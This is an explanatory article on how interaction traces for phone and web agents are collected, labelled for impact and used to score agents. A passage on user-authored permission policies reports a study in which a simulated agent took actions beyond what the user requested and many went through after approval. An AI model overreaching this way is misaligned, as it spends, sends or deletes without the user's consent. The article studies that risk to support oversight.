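# Synthesised and Collected Interaction Data for AI Agents: Risk Level, Domain Coverage and What Evaluations Can Show

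## What is interaction data, and where does it come from?

A computer-use agent is a program, built around a language model, that operates apps and websites through the same screens people use. It receives an instruction in ordinary words, takes in the current screen, chooses an action such as tapping or typing, and then takes in the resulting screen. Developers train and test these agents on interaction data, which consists of stored records of screens, actions and the task behind them. Paid workers make some of these records, models generate others, and others come from people's ordinary phone use. Most claims about how well or how safely an agent behaves are based on such records, so it matters who made them and why.

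### A password change, step by step

The unit of interaction data is the trace, which many papers call a trajectory: a recorded sequence of screens and actions, usually with its task attached. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, write it as a list of pairs,

τ = (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ)

where oₜ is what the screen shows at step t and aₜ is the single action that follows. Suppose the instruction is "Change my account password in the shopping app". An invented trace for it might run like this:

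| Screen | Action |
|---|---|
| Phone's home screen | Open the shopping app |
| App's front page | Tap "Account" |
| Account page | Tap "Login and security" |
| Security page | Tap "Change password" |
| Form with two empty fields | Type the current password |
| Form with one field filled | Type the new password |
| Form with both fields filled | Tap "Save" |
| Message: "Password updated" | (none) |

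The layout follows AndroidControl, a public collection of phone traces that Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. Each trace contains the goal, the screenshots, the actions between them (always one fewer than the screenshots) and a short written instruction for each step. It also contains each screen's accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the buttons, labels and text fields shown. Each entry includes details such as whether the element is clickable and whether it is a password field.

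Six of the seven actions in the table are harmless navigation and typing. The other, the tap on "Save", changes the account's password. Screenshots can't confirm that the account now opens with the new password and no longer with the old one, because that state is stored on the shop's server. If the agent mistyped the new password, the trace could still end with the same success message.

### Four sources

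A task demonstration is a trace that a person records while carrying out a stated task for a dataset. For AndroidControl, Li and colleagues gave paid annotators a generic description of something an app can do. The annotators turned it into a concrete task in an app of their choice, wrote the task down and performed it on a phone they controlled from a web browser. For a password change, the description might be "in a shopping app you can manage your account details", and the annotator would then perform the seven actions, typing a short note before each. Annotators may not have chosen that task, though, because the project did not require them to enter private information.

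Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025), at Apple and the University of Washington, started from the consequences instead. For *From Interaction to Impact* they gave participants test accounts and asked them to look for actions that people would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent. This yields an elicited trace: one recorded by a participant whose brief is to explore an app and find actions of a given kind. The participant goes through the settings wondering what could go wrong, comes across the password form, describes the action, and only then records it, on an account that belongs to the study. (A participant in the pilot did try to change a password, and had trouble finding the form.)

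A trace is machine-synthesised if a model or program produced the task, the actions or both. *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two methods of producing tasks. In the older method, a language model proposes tasks from a description of the app. In the newer one, a program first explores the app, and a model then writes tasks to fit the screens the program reached. For example, a program tapping at random might land on the "Change password" form, and a model might then write an instruction to change the password. An agent then carries out the instruction, often in an emulator, which is a software copy of a phone.

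The next step is commonly a model judge, a language model that decides whether a trace succeeded or is worth keeping. The judge in *Act2Intention* receives the intention, the ordered steps and the final screenshot, and returns true or false with a score from 0 to 100. It is prompted to be strict and to fail any trace whose final state is uncertain. For the password change, it would see the "Password updated" message but nothing from the server.

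Logged use records what people or deployed agents did for their own purposes, outside any assigned task. Yan and colleagues worked with logs that a smartphone manufacturer had collected from recruited participants. A recorder ran during normal phone use. Each time participants switched apps, it asked what they wanted to do in the new app, then stored screens and actions until the next switch. The manufacturer screened out private details before sharing the logs. If such a log showed someone changing a password, they would have done it for a reason of their own, such as forgetting the old one or receiving a worrying email, and the characters they typed would presumably have been removed.

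Logs of deployed agents are quite different. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data on individual tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a model's request to run code, send a message or use other software. Anthropic cannot link these calls into sequences, and privacy constraints prevent its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, also relies on automated classifiers, and no researcher reads the messages. Everything in the table above might appear in such records as one entry in a count of account-settings calls.

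The boundaries between the sources are not sharp. *FingerTip 20K* (2025), for example, falls somewhere between logged use and demonstration. Participants used their own phones and acted on their own real intentions, but they had to open a recording app, write down what they wanted and then demonstrate it, up to twelve times a day. They also chose what to upload, which matters because they could leave out sensitive tasks such as changing a bank password.

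Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PersonalAlign* on the same records, which contain the time and setting as well as the instruction, actions and screens. They point out that most datasets assume complete instructions, whereas people in daily life leave out what they expect an assistant to know already. For example, someone with accounts at four shops might say "Change my shop password" without naming the shop.

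A single dataset can also mix sources, so the label should apply to each trace rather than to the whole dataset. Yan and colleagues separate three subsets: real traces from real users, generated traces based on profiles of those users, and generated traces based on generated profiles. *FC-MIR* (2025) combines traces made by an agent, traces that simulate user behaviour, and a small set from real users. It includes the real traces because an agent's path through an app may differ from a person's.

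### Two meanings of "synthesised"

"Synthesised" has two meanings in this literature. Zhang and colleagues call their collection effort a "data synthesis study" and its product "human-synthesized" traces, meaning that people made them on request. Elsewhere the word usually means that a model produced the data. Cheng and colleagues use "task and trajectory synthesis" in that sense, as do Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024) in *OS-Genesis*, whose "reverse task synthesis" infers a task from a stretch of automated exploration. A claim that synthesised data contain many risky actions could therefore be true of one kind and false of the other. Here, elicited traces are those people produce on request, and machine-synthesised traces are those models and programs produce.

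### Scoring an agent

The kind of test that is easier to run uses a fixed dataset. The tester gives the agent an instruction, one recorded screen and usually the actions so far, asks for the next action, and compares the answer with what the person in the recording did. Step accuracy is the share of actions that the agent predicts correctly. Li and colleagues count a tap as correct if it lands anywhere inside the right button, and treat the "go back" command as equivalent to tapping an on-screen Back button. The agent always receives the recorded next screen, whatever it answers, so a mistake never affects the screens that follow.

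An agent can therefore have high step accuracy and still be unlikely to finish a task. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can never recover from an error, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the seven-step password change succeeds about 70% of the time. Li and colleagues make the same simplifying assumption and calculate that an agent needs about 99% accuracy per step to complete a five-step task 95% of the time.

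Step accuracy can also underrate an agent. An agent that reached the new password through a "Forgot password?" link would lose points from the first tap that differed from the recording. In *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) object to step matching partly because a task has several good routes, apps do not always respond the same way, and agents can correct their own mistakes. They still accept that scores on recorded human data correlate with real-world performance. Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that fixed datasets fundamentally cannot test recovery from error. This follows from the recording, which supplies the same next screen whatever the agent does.

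The alternative is a running environment, where the agent's actions take effect in working software. For each task, AndroidWorld prepares an emulated phone, lets the agent act, inspects the phone afterwards and cleans up. If the task was to send a text message, it checks the phone's message database for that message. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains that the emulator can also return to an identical starting state between runs. The score is the task success rate, the share of whole tasks completed.

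The password change would not fit into AndroidWorld. To keep runs reproducible, Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and can store their data on the device, whereas a shop account needs a login and keeps its data on a server. *FingerTip 20K* used a physical phone, because most Chinese apps will not run on emulators, and its evaluators checked the end state by hand, which works but is slow. Rawles and colleagues note that human judging scales poorly and that model judges are not fully reliable. The tasks easiest to score reliably therefore seem to be those whose effects stay inside the phone, but many of the actions people worry about have effects outside it.

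Researchers commonly use fixed datasets for both training and testing. Li and colleagues set aside 13,604 AndroidControl traces for training and a much smaller number for tests. An in-domain test (721 traces here) draws on the same mix as the training data. An out-of-domain test uses apps, tasks or app categories that are not in the training data. All of these traces still come from one collection effort, with the same set of annotators and rules. If nobody in that effort recorded a password change, then neither the training data nor any of the tests, including the out-of-domain ones, contains one.

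### Risk, coverage and the mix of cases

An impact level rates how consequential an action is. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators, an action has minimal impact if it can safely run automatically, moderate impact if the user would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant impact if the user would insist on doing it personally. Searching for a pair of shoes is minimal, buying them is plausibly moderate, and deleting an account that nobody can restore is significant. A password change could reasonably be rated moderate or significant. Anthropic instead has its model Claude rate the risk of single tool calls from 1 to 10. There is no obvious way to convert between the two scales, partly because Zhang and colleagues rate a whole sequence of actions up to its final step.

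Domain coverage is the share of a stated list of activities, app types or occupations that a dataset contains. If the list has ten activities and the dataset contains three of them, such as browsing, shopping and messaging, coverage is 30%. The choice of list matters because a dataset could include every category in an app store and still contain only searches.

The base rate of a property is the share of cases in a population that have it. If 20 of 1,000 traces involve an action of significant impact, the base rate is 2%. The rate also depends on whether traces or steps are counted, since the password change is one risky trace out of one, or one risky step out of seven. When a base rate is very low, testers sometimes build an enriched test set, which has a higher share of the rare cases than ordinary use does, such as 500 risky traces in 1,000.

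Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a system was trained or tested on and the mix it later meets, as when an agent that learned mostly from product searches goes to work for someone who keeps asking it to move money. Its effect on a score is simple to write down. Sort the test cases into k kinds, let w be the share of each kind in the test and s the agent's success rate on that kind. Then

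score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

A hypothetical agent completes 90% of browsing tasks and 40% of account changes. It scores 87.5% on a test with 95% browsing tasks and 5% account changes, but 65% on a test split evenly between the two. Only the mix of tasks differs, and anyone who knows the success rate for each type of task can convert one score into the other.

The conversion fails if the test contains no tasks of a given kind, because the score then contains no information about that kind. It also fails if success rates change with the source. For example, changing the password of a study's test account may be easier or harder than changing the password of a real account. Both problems could arise with any of the four sources. If the sources differ in how often they contain risky actions and in which activities they cover, what can we infer from an agent's score on one about its behaviour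 on another?

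## What happens when participants are asked to find consequential actions?

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to find consequential actions, and annotators rated 73.2% of the usable traces as having moderate or significant impact. The same team gave those ratings to only 7.80% of a sample from AndroidControl and 1.86% of a sample from MoTIF, an older public collection of Android traces. The request probably produced most of that gap. The ratings also measure how willing people are to let an agent take an action, which can differ from how much harm the action does.

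### What counts as an impact

Zhang and colleagues define an impact as a real-world consequence that follows directly from something the user actively does. They exclude the side effects of software working in the background, such as a social media feed changing its recommendations after the user scrolls through it, which they consider too subtle to quantify.

The researchers drafted a taxonomy of impacts and revised it in four one-hour workshops with 12 experts in language models, AI safety and the automated understanding of screens, all from one large technology company. The experts first looked through a list of apps drawn from the 27 categories of Apple's App Store and added others they used. They then brainstormed "unsafe" actions, where "unsafe" referred to how comfortable a person might feel if an agent acted without asking. The researchers had them imagine a voice assistant acting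 for them while their hands and eyes were busy.

The final taxonomy has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones. (The published table has 36 rows, apparently because "Privacy and Data Sharing" appears under two headings.)

| General category | Rows in the table | An example |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | 5 | Buying a product, as opposed to searching for it |
| Impact on the interface | 5 | Refreshing a news feed |
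| Impact on self | 4 | Giving an app access to one's location |
| Impact on other users | 3 | Sharing a contact's details without consent |
| Reversibility | 5 | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| Roll-back effects | 3 | Cancelling an order, which triggers confirmation emails |
| Idempotency (the effect of repeating an action) | 3 | Pressing "Submit" again on a form already sent |
| Statefulness (dependence on circumstances) | 3 | Logging in to a bank from abroad, which triggers extra checks |
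| Execution verification | 2 | Turning off garden watering by phone |
| Impact scope (when the effect arrives) | 3 | Keeping a screenshot of private information |

The workshops added a category for other people, which the researchers' draft lacked. It covers sending content to others, exposing their data, and changing how they see the user. One action can do several of these at once. A user who posts a friend's private news on social media shares content, exposes the friend's data and probably changes the friend's opinion of them, and deleting the post later doesn't make anyone forget it.

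Reversibility also became more complicated. The draft had three grades: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. The experts pointed out that reversibility can also depend on time and on the stage of a process. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message only for a couple of minutes, and a buyer can cancel an order before it ships but must return the goods afterwards. The final taxonomy has an option for each of these cases and a separate category, roll-back effects, for whatever remains after an action has been undone.

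Even with these additions, it can be hard to choose a label. Account deletion, for example, could fit two of the five reversibility options. If the owner can restore the account by confirming who they are, deletion takes several steps to reverse. If only customer service can restore it, deletion is irreversible without outside help. The right label depends on the company's recovery policy, which the screen with the "Delete" button may not mention.

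### From exploring to recording

To collect the data, Zhang and colleagues recruited 15 people from their own institution, aged 18 to 69, who used smartphones in daily life. Each participant controlled an iOS device in a remote device cloud through a web browser, using a mouse and keyboard. Test accounts covered most of the apps, and a tool pasted in the usernames and passwords.

The study drew on 97 apps from the top of the free-app rankings and the workshop experts' suggestions. Participants received apps at random, with some balancing so that each app got similar attention. For each app, they brainstormed actions that might have significant consequences and aimed to record at least three or four, but could stop earlier if the app didn't offer enough. They produced 250 traces, about 2.6 per listed app, so they evidently fell short of the target in many cases.

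The researchers changed the order of the participants' work after a pilot. In the first version, participants carried out an action up to its final step and then wrote down what they had intended. This didn't suit unfamiliar apps, because people often couldn't tell whether an action was possible until they reached the last screen. The pilot participant who tried to change a password went through several tabs and rounds of trial and error, and the irrelevant screens risked ending up in the data. In the revised workflow, participants explored the app freely before describing and recording the action. The system took screenshots continuously until participants stopped it, and the researchers later removed near-identical ones.

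The revision made the traces cleaner but somewhat less realistic. Participants had already found the route before they recorded it, so the traces leave out their wrong turns. The workflow also filters out actions that a participant thought of but couldn't find, which could include some important ones that companies place deep in their menus, such as closing an account.

### What the participants found

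The 250 traces contained 1,328 screens, an average of 5.3 each. Two of 16 trained annotators then reviewed each trace with its written description, answered questions from the taxonomy and rated the overall impact. A third annotator stepped in when they disagreed. The annotators set aside 41 traces as incomplete, which left 209. Of these, 50 had significant impact (23.9%), 103 moderate (49.3%) and 56 minimal (26.8%).

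Asking participants for consequential actions doesn't guarantee getting them. Annotators rated 56 traces as minimal, more than a quarter of the usable total, meaning they would have let an agent go ahead without asking. Some participants may have run out of better candidates in a simple app, or participants and annotators may have had different ideas of what is worrying.

Zhang and colleagues put random samples from AndroidControl and MoTIF through the same annotation process. They report percentages, from which the counts below follow.

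| | Elicited traces | AndroidControl sample | MoTIF sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces before incomplete ones were removed | 250 | 760 | 559 |
| Complete and labelled | 209 | 744 | 484 |
| At least moderate impact | 153 (73.2%) | about 58 (7.80%) | about 9 (1.86%) |
| Browsing and searching | about 45 (21.5%) | about 460 (61.8%) | about 353 (73.0%) |

The elicited traces also covered more kinds of activity, including account and file management, travel services, messaging and social media. The researchers built their list of activities by coding the actions that the workshop experts brainstormed and comparing them with the actions in the datasets. This probably favours the elicited traces somewhat, because a list that starts from consequential actions will divide those into many categories but leave harmless activity in one large group. A dataset of harmless tasks will then look narrow even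 if the tasks vary widely.

### Why the gap is so wide

The 73.2% figure doesn't estimate how often people do consequential things on their phones. Participants were instructed to find such things, and the percentage mostly reflects how well they managed it. The same problem affects *WebGuard* (2025), a dataset of website actions with risk labels. Its annotators were instructed to label every state-changing action on a page, meaning every action that alters something. They labelled 1,108 actions as high-risk, 2,284 as low-risk and 1,564 as safe, so about 68% were not safe. This percentage also reflects the instruction more than ordinary use, because people don't normally take every state-changing action on the pages they visit.

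AndroidControl and MoTIF are not samples of ordinary use either. Li and colleagues commissioned AndroidControl's demonstrations of everyday tasks. Burns, Arsan and colleagues (2022) collected MoTIF, described in *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility*, by asking people for "functional or navigational" commands, which favours finding one's way around an app. The three percentages therefore compare sets of instructions, and the rate of consequential actions in people's own phone use could be higher or lower than any of them.

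The collections differ in more than the instruction given to participants. The elicited traces come from remote iOS devices, whereas both older collections used physical Android phones. The new study covers 97 apps, compared with 125 in MoTIF and 833 in AndroidControl. The kind of app also matters, since an app for sending money offers more chances of serious consequences than a calculator does. Annotators could presumably tell iPhone screens from Android ones, which might have influenced their ratings if they knew the new study's purpose. A cleaner test would give one group of participants the same apps and devices, and ask half for everyday tasks and half for consequential ones.

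The annotators labelled only 5% of AndroidControl and 9% of MoTIF, but the samples were random, and the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases it contains. A standard 95% interval for the share of consequential traces runs from about 6% to 10% for AndroidControl and from about 1% to 3.5% for MoTIF. Removing incomplete traces makes little difference to the comparison. Even if every trace removed from the older samples was consequential and every trace removed from the elicited set was harmless, the shares would be 61% for the elicited traces, 10% for AndroidControl and 15% for MoTIF.

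The large amount of browsing in the older datasets doesn't fully explain their low risk level, judging by a rough check on AndroidControl that assumes each trace belongs to one activity. AndroidControl has about 284 labelled traces outside browsing and searching. Even if all 58 of its consequential traces were among them, only about 20% of these tasks would have at least moderate impact. In the elicited set, 164 traces fall outside browsing. At most 45 of the set's 153 consequential traces could be browsing, so at least 108 of the 164, or about 66%, must be consequential. For example, an AndroidControl task might be to set an alarm, while an elicited task in the same clock app might be to delete all the alarms. Adding more activities to a dataset therefore wouldn't necessarily raise its risk level to that of the elicited traces.

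The datasets also differ in size, which the percentages don't show. AndroidControl has 15,283 traces, and at a rate of 7.80% about 1,200 of them would have at least moderate impact, nearly eight times as many as in the elicited collection. Someone willing to label all of AndroidControl could probably extract a larger set than the one Zhang and colleagues collected. It is less clear whether that set would include the more serious cases, because their text combines moderate and significant impact when it compares the datasets.

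### How far the annotators agreed

Zhang and colleagues report that the first two annotators gave the same overall impact level 95.0% of the time, but agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time and on user intent 51.6% of the time. Annotators could select several answers for user intent, which makes exact agreement harder. So they mostly agreed on whether they would let an agent act, but much less on the properties of the action that might justify the decision.

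Reversibility is hard to judge partly because screenshots don't settle it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, worked on the same problem for 536 tools that agents can call. They count an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or program responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When Sufi reviewed a sample of their draft labels, 75 of his 148 ratings matched. This is weak evidence because he mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, and they say it isn't independent agreement. The reasons for the mismatches are more useful, and included different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could undo it. A recorded phone screen often shows neither.

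The worked examples that Zhang and colleagues wrote for language models have the same difficulty. In one, about a screenshot of a credit card number, the label for roll-back effects is a return to the initial state, because the user can delete the image. But according to the accompanying explanation, deleting the image doesn't undo the exposure of the number.

The 95.0% agreement is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify which traces it covers. The coverage matters because most traces from the older datasets are easy to rate. If the figure covers all 1,437 labelled traces (the paper gives the total as 1,439), the first two annotators disagreed on about 72. Those disagreements may well have been concentrated among the 220 traces that ended up with at least moderate impact. If all of them were, the annotators disagreed on about a third of the cases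 that matter most. If the figure covers only the 209 elicited traces, they disagreed on about ten, which would be impressive.

Zhang and colleagues also remark that annotators disagreed about what was impactful. Some agreed on the detailed categories but not on whether an action was moderate or significant. The researchers' own examples show how easily this happens. In their instructions to annotators, they illustrated moderate impact with a shopping cart whose contents the user would want summarised before buying. In an example for the language models, they rated pressing the purchase button on Amazon as significant. It seems safest to rely on the boundary between minimal impact and the rest, and to treat the 23.9% and 49.3% as less certain.

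### Willingness and harm

The study did not measure harm, and people can want to perform an action themselves for many reasons besides harm. Someone might insist on writing a condolence message themselves, even if an agent's version would do no harm. But they might let an agent accept an app's request for location data, which could expose them for years.

Later research on delegation shows that such preferences also depend on factors other than an action's consequences. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed adults' preferences across 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Automation appealed more to people who trusted the AI, had already used it for the task or expected to save money, and less to those who worried about losing personal fulfilment. Respondents also distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out and who should make the final decision, whereas a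 scale with three impact levels merges the two.

The choice of annotators might matter as well. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that people rely on a chat assistant less for updating and deleting stored records, which can destroy data, than for reading and creating them. Instead, the use of chat depended more on who the user was than on the operation. The study measured use of an assistant, not ratings of recorded screens, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that a different team of 16 could have drawn the line between minimal and moderate elsewhere.

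People's stated wish to confirm an action can also differ from what they do when the request arrives. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) adapted the impact and reversibility concepts of Zhang and colleagues for an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 35 first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then faced 245 overreaching actions in total, of which 148 went through, 133 after a person approved them. The result suggests that asking for confirmation often won't stop an unwanted action, so developers can't treat actions of moderate impact as safe just because the agent asks first.

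### Actions that nobody could record

Zhang and colleagues report that the workshop experts brainstormed smart-home automation, dealings with public services and legal compliance, but that participants often couldn't record these because they lacked the connected devices or the real-life circumstances. For example, a person can't realistically dispute a tax bill through a test account with no tax history. The paper lists smart homes among the domains it collected, however, so some traces may come from smart-home apps with no device attached.

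The accounts were also new to the people using them, and the devices belonged to someone else. The researchers acknowledge that this made realistic data harder to produce, and that the traces lack routine and repeated actions. One recorded action cleared a calculator history that was already empty. On a phone someone has used for years, the same action might remove something the owner needs, so it could deserve a higher rating in real use than it received in the study.

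Delayed effects are rare in the data too. Participants had to produce an impact during the session, so they tended to choose actions with immediate results. Almost all the traces fell into the same options for execution verification and impact scope, and the researchers left both categories out when they tested language models on the taxonomy. Yet the workshops had produced some worrying examples of delayed effects. One expert had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and didn't notice immediately, and the change affected her learning for a long time. In the researchers' own example, a phone command to turn off a garden's watering system fails, and the owner doesn't find out until a large water bill arrives.

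## What do collection rules and study settings leave out of human data?

Test accounts and borrowed devices limited what participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could record. Task demonstrations have similar limits, and their collectors add further rules, mostly for good reasons: to protect annotators' privacy, to spare strangers from fake bookings, and to make traces easy to score. These rules also change which tasks and actions end up in the data.

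AndroidControl works well as the main case because Li and colleagues describe its rules in some detail. Twenty paid contractors, each trained for several weeks, recorded its 15,283 traces over a year, about 760 each. Three other collections show which of these choices vary. MoTIF is an older set of Android traces from Burns and colleagues. Mind2Web (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks collected on 137 real websites. GUIOdyssey consists of phone tasks that move between apps, such as looking something up in a browser and writing it down in a document.

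| Collection | Who recorded | Where task ideas came from | Device and account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | 20 trained contractors | App features described by a language model | Physical phone, not the annotator's own |
| MoTIF | Freelancers, with separate groups for writing and demonstrating tasks | Annotators exploring an app | Physical phone reached through a website; anonymised logins |
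| Mind2Web | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs | Annotators, after seeing model-written examples | Remote browser; anonymous accounts |
| *GUIOdyssey* | Consenting participants | Six categories, including shopping and social sharing | Emulated devices; temporary accounts |

### Where the ideas for tasks come from

AndroidControl's annotators created tasks from feature descriptions written by a language model, such as "in a note taking app you can create a new note with details". The descriptions covered 40 app categories.

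Free choice of app brought 833 apps into the collection, including regional and little-known ones. This variety affects scores because popular apps tend to have better-labelled screens and simpler layouts. The best model that Li and colleagues trained reached 82.5% step accuracy on Google's own apps and 58.7% on other developers' apps. MoTIF, by contrast, includes only apps with at least 50,000 downloads and a rating of at least four out of five.

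Annotators had less freedom over the activity. A model asked what note-taking apps can do will probably mention creating and searching notes before it mentions revoking a colleague's access to a shared one. If so, the descriptions skewed the collection towards common, harmless features. This is an inference about what the model left out of its list.

Model-written prompts can include risky tasks, though. For Mind2Web, ChatGPT wrote 50 example tasks for each website, and annotators saw a random ten. The published examples for an airline's site include booking a return flight for under $800 and cancelling a car rental. Annotators could use the examples only as inspiration, and Deng and colleagues rejected proposals that closely resembled them. The prompt may explain the difference from AndroidControl, because it asked for practical daily tasks with invented names, dates and reservation details.

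Mind2Web also required each task to take several rounds of interaction, which excludes anything a person does with one click. Deng and colleagues stopped offering a website to annotators once it had about 20 tasks. This cap makes the collection broad, but a shop people visit every week contributes about as many tasks as a site they visit once a year, so task counts reveal little about how often people use each site.

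Pay may also have affected which tasks workers proposed. They received $0.80 for each approved task, which was meant to come to about $10.10 an hour and implies a little under five minutes per task. This gave them a reason to propose tasks that were quick and likely to pass review, but whether they did so is unknown.

To broaden the range of task ideas, Li and colleagues asked annotators in the last four months to impersonate 20 personas. A language model had written the personas' profiles, which included details such as occupation, family relationships, weekend plans and a typical day. A persona could well prompt tasks that the annotator wouldn't otherwise think of, such as a parent rearranging a school pick-up. But the persona has no real children and no messages from the school, and the model's picture of a parent's day may be a stereotype. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the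 personas helped by comparing the last four months with the first eight, because the fields that Li and colleagues list for each published trace don't include the date, the annotator or the persona.

### Instructions that leave nothing out

AndroidControl's annotators had to write instructions that anyone could interpret without ambiguity, and to name the app unless it was obvious. Li and colleagues wanted to test agents that have no memory of the user, get a single instruction and can't ask questions, so that instruction had to contain the whole request.

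Ninety percent of the instructions have between 8 and 34 words, whereas MoTIF's commands average 5.6 words and nearly all have fewer than ten. Burns and colleagues set no format for MoTIF's commands and asked annotators to write as if they were telling the app what to do. Some commands were a single word, such as "refresh". Part of the difference in length comes from the setting, because MoTIF's annotators were already looking at one app and had no reason to name it.

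One AndroidControl instruction asks the agent to open Amazon, search for a particular brand of basmati rice and add 5 kg of it to the cart. At home, the same person might say "get more rice". An agent would have to work out the shop, the brand and the amount, and whether "get" allows it to spend money. The last uncertainty matters most for safety, and the rule against ambiguity removes it from the data.

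The Mind2Web researchers also removed ambiguity after the recording by comparing each description with the recorded actions and editing 390 of the 2,350 descriptions (17%) to match more closely. The edited descriptions are partly based on the behaviour they were supposed to cause, and an agent tested on them may receive details that the annotator left out.

Scoring creates the same pressure in test sets. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a collection of tedious tasks on simulated websites, explicitly told its annotators to eliminate ambiguity from both the tasks and the criteria for judging them. Automatic scoring requires a definition of what counts as a correct answer, and a vague request may have several correct answers.

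Burns and colleagues did more than the others to include requests that fail. They gave commands written for one app to a second group of annotators, who tried them in a different app of the same category. For example, annotators using Spotify were asked to open the settings and clear the search history, but the settings only had an option to delete the cache. Annotators who could not complete a command gave a reason and could ask a follow-up question.

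| Outcome of the attempt | Number |
|---|---|
| Completed | 3,337 |
| Impossible in this app | 911 |
| Request unclear or incomplete | 159 |
| Perhaps possible, but the annotator couldn't see how, or another task had to come first | 300 |
| Total | 4,707 |

About 29% of the attempts failed, but this isn't an estimate of how often people ask for impossible things. Only 16.8% of the infeasible tasks, or about 5% of all tasks, came from commands that stayed with the app they were written for. The researchers produced most of the others by moving commands between apps. Some tasks became infeasible because the app had changed. For example, a command written for NASA's app referred to features no longer on the screen.

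The method also produced many more impossible requests than vague ones. Annotators called the request unclear in only 3.4% of attempts, so vague requests are uncommon even in a collection designed to include failures. The impossible requests are still useful, because even the best classifier that Burns and colleagues trained to recognise them labelled 44% as feasible, and an agent relying on it would have acted on those requests. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu and colleagues approached vagueness more directly by using records of people's past behaviour to fill in what their instructions omit.

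### Traces without detours

Li and colleagues instructed annotators to avoid unnecessary actions. For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues went further and had workers rehearse. Workers first explored the website and practised the task with the recorder off, closing pop-up windows and clearing CAPTCHAs. They then returned to the homepage, reset anything they had changed, and started recording. At each step they picked an element, then used a separate window to confirm the action or discard a wrong choice. The researchers later cut extraneous steps from 187 traces, or 8%.

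That 8% counts only the surplus steps left after the rehearsal and the discard button, so it doesn't measure how often people wander. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that pop-ups and CAPTCHAs are a significant part of the real web and that agents will need to handle them.

An agent trained to imitate such traces gets many examples of the right action on the right screen, but few of what to do after opening the wrong menu. AndroidControl's record of earlier actions has a similar gap. Li and colleagues point out that those actions most likely succeeded, whereas on a real phone an action can fail because the screen and the agent are out of sync. If a payment page freezes after the agent presses "Pay", pressing it again might make a second payment. Clean traces would rarely teach an agent to check whether the first payment went through, though experiments are needed to show how much this affects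 behaviour.

Like MoTIF, the other two phone collections keep some failures. AndroidControl's annotators tagged a trace as infeasible if the app lacked the function and as failed if an error stopped them. GUIOdyssey has an "impossible" marker that ends a trace. In one published example, the task was to plan a trip to New York and arrange a stay, using the social media app Threads and Booking.com. The annotator opened Threads, searched for an itinerary, found no results and marked the task as impossible after five actions.

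Someone who needed a hotel would probably have tried different search words or gone straight to Booking.com. The annotator didn't need one and had no reason to persist, so the trace stops before the only step that could have cost money. This is only one example, but it shows how a study setting can remove risk even when no rule forbids risky actions.

The collections also differ in how many routes they record for the same task. AndroidControl has 14,548 different instructions among its 15,283 traces, so for nearly every task it records only one person's route. For MoTIF, Burns and colleagues collected at least five demonstrations for each pairing of a task with an app, partly to capture different ways of doing it. This reduced the variety of tasks, and Li and colleagues count only 276 distinct instructions in MoTIF's demonstrations.

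### Why privacy and safety rules remove consequential actions

When an action has serious consequences, it is usually because it involves someone's identity, money, stored data or relationships, which collectors have good reason to keep out of a public dataset. *GUIOdyssey* used temporary accounts with made-up usernames and no personal information. Deng and colleagues gave workers anonymous accounts and told them not to enter personal or sensitive data. AndroidControl had a milder rule, under which annotators didn't have to enter private information but apparently could. One of its published tasks is to share a book with a named friend at an email address, though the name and address may be invented.

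Data collected with an empty account leaves out some actions, because there are no past orders to return and no saved card to pay with. Other actions remain possible but matter less, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the calculator history to be cleared was already empty.

Collectors deliberately excluded some actions, including logging in. Burns and colleagues treated login as a separate task and told annotators to start recording after logging in. This keeps passwords out of the traces but also leaves out the stage where an agent with a real account has to deal with credentials and security checks, or hand control back to the user.

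The researchers also excluded dating apps, at least in part. They had annotators write commands for these apps to learn what people might want to automate, but ruled out demonstrations to protect privacy. A mistake in a dating app could embarrass or expose another person, so the demonstrations omit this category of possible harm to others.

Another problem for Mind2Web was that its workers used live websites, where booking a fake appointment could take the slot from a real customer. Deng and colleagues therefore added an action called "Click (Fake)", which the tool records but never carries out. Workers could use it for anything that changes the state of the world, such as posting a comment.

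This is better than banning such tasks, because the trace keeps the click that commits the user. But it can't show what the website does next, such as displaying a confirmation page, adding an unexpected fee or reporting that the slot has gone. Deng and colleagues also suggest that an agent which predicts a fake click could ask the user before acting, which would make these clicks labels for actions that need the user's approval. However, they report that the tool records fake and normal clicks in the same way, and the dataset's format has only three operations (click, type and select). From that description, it is hard to see how a model would learn the difference.

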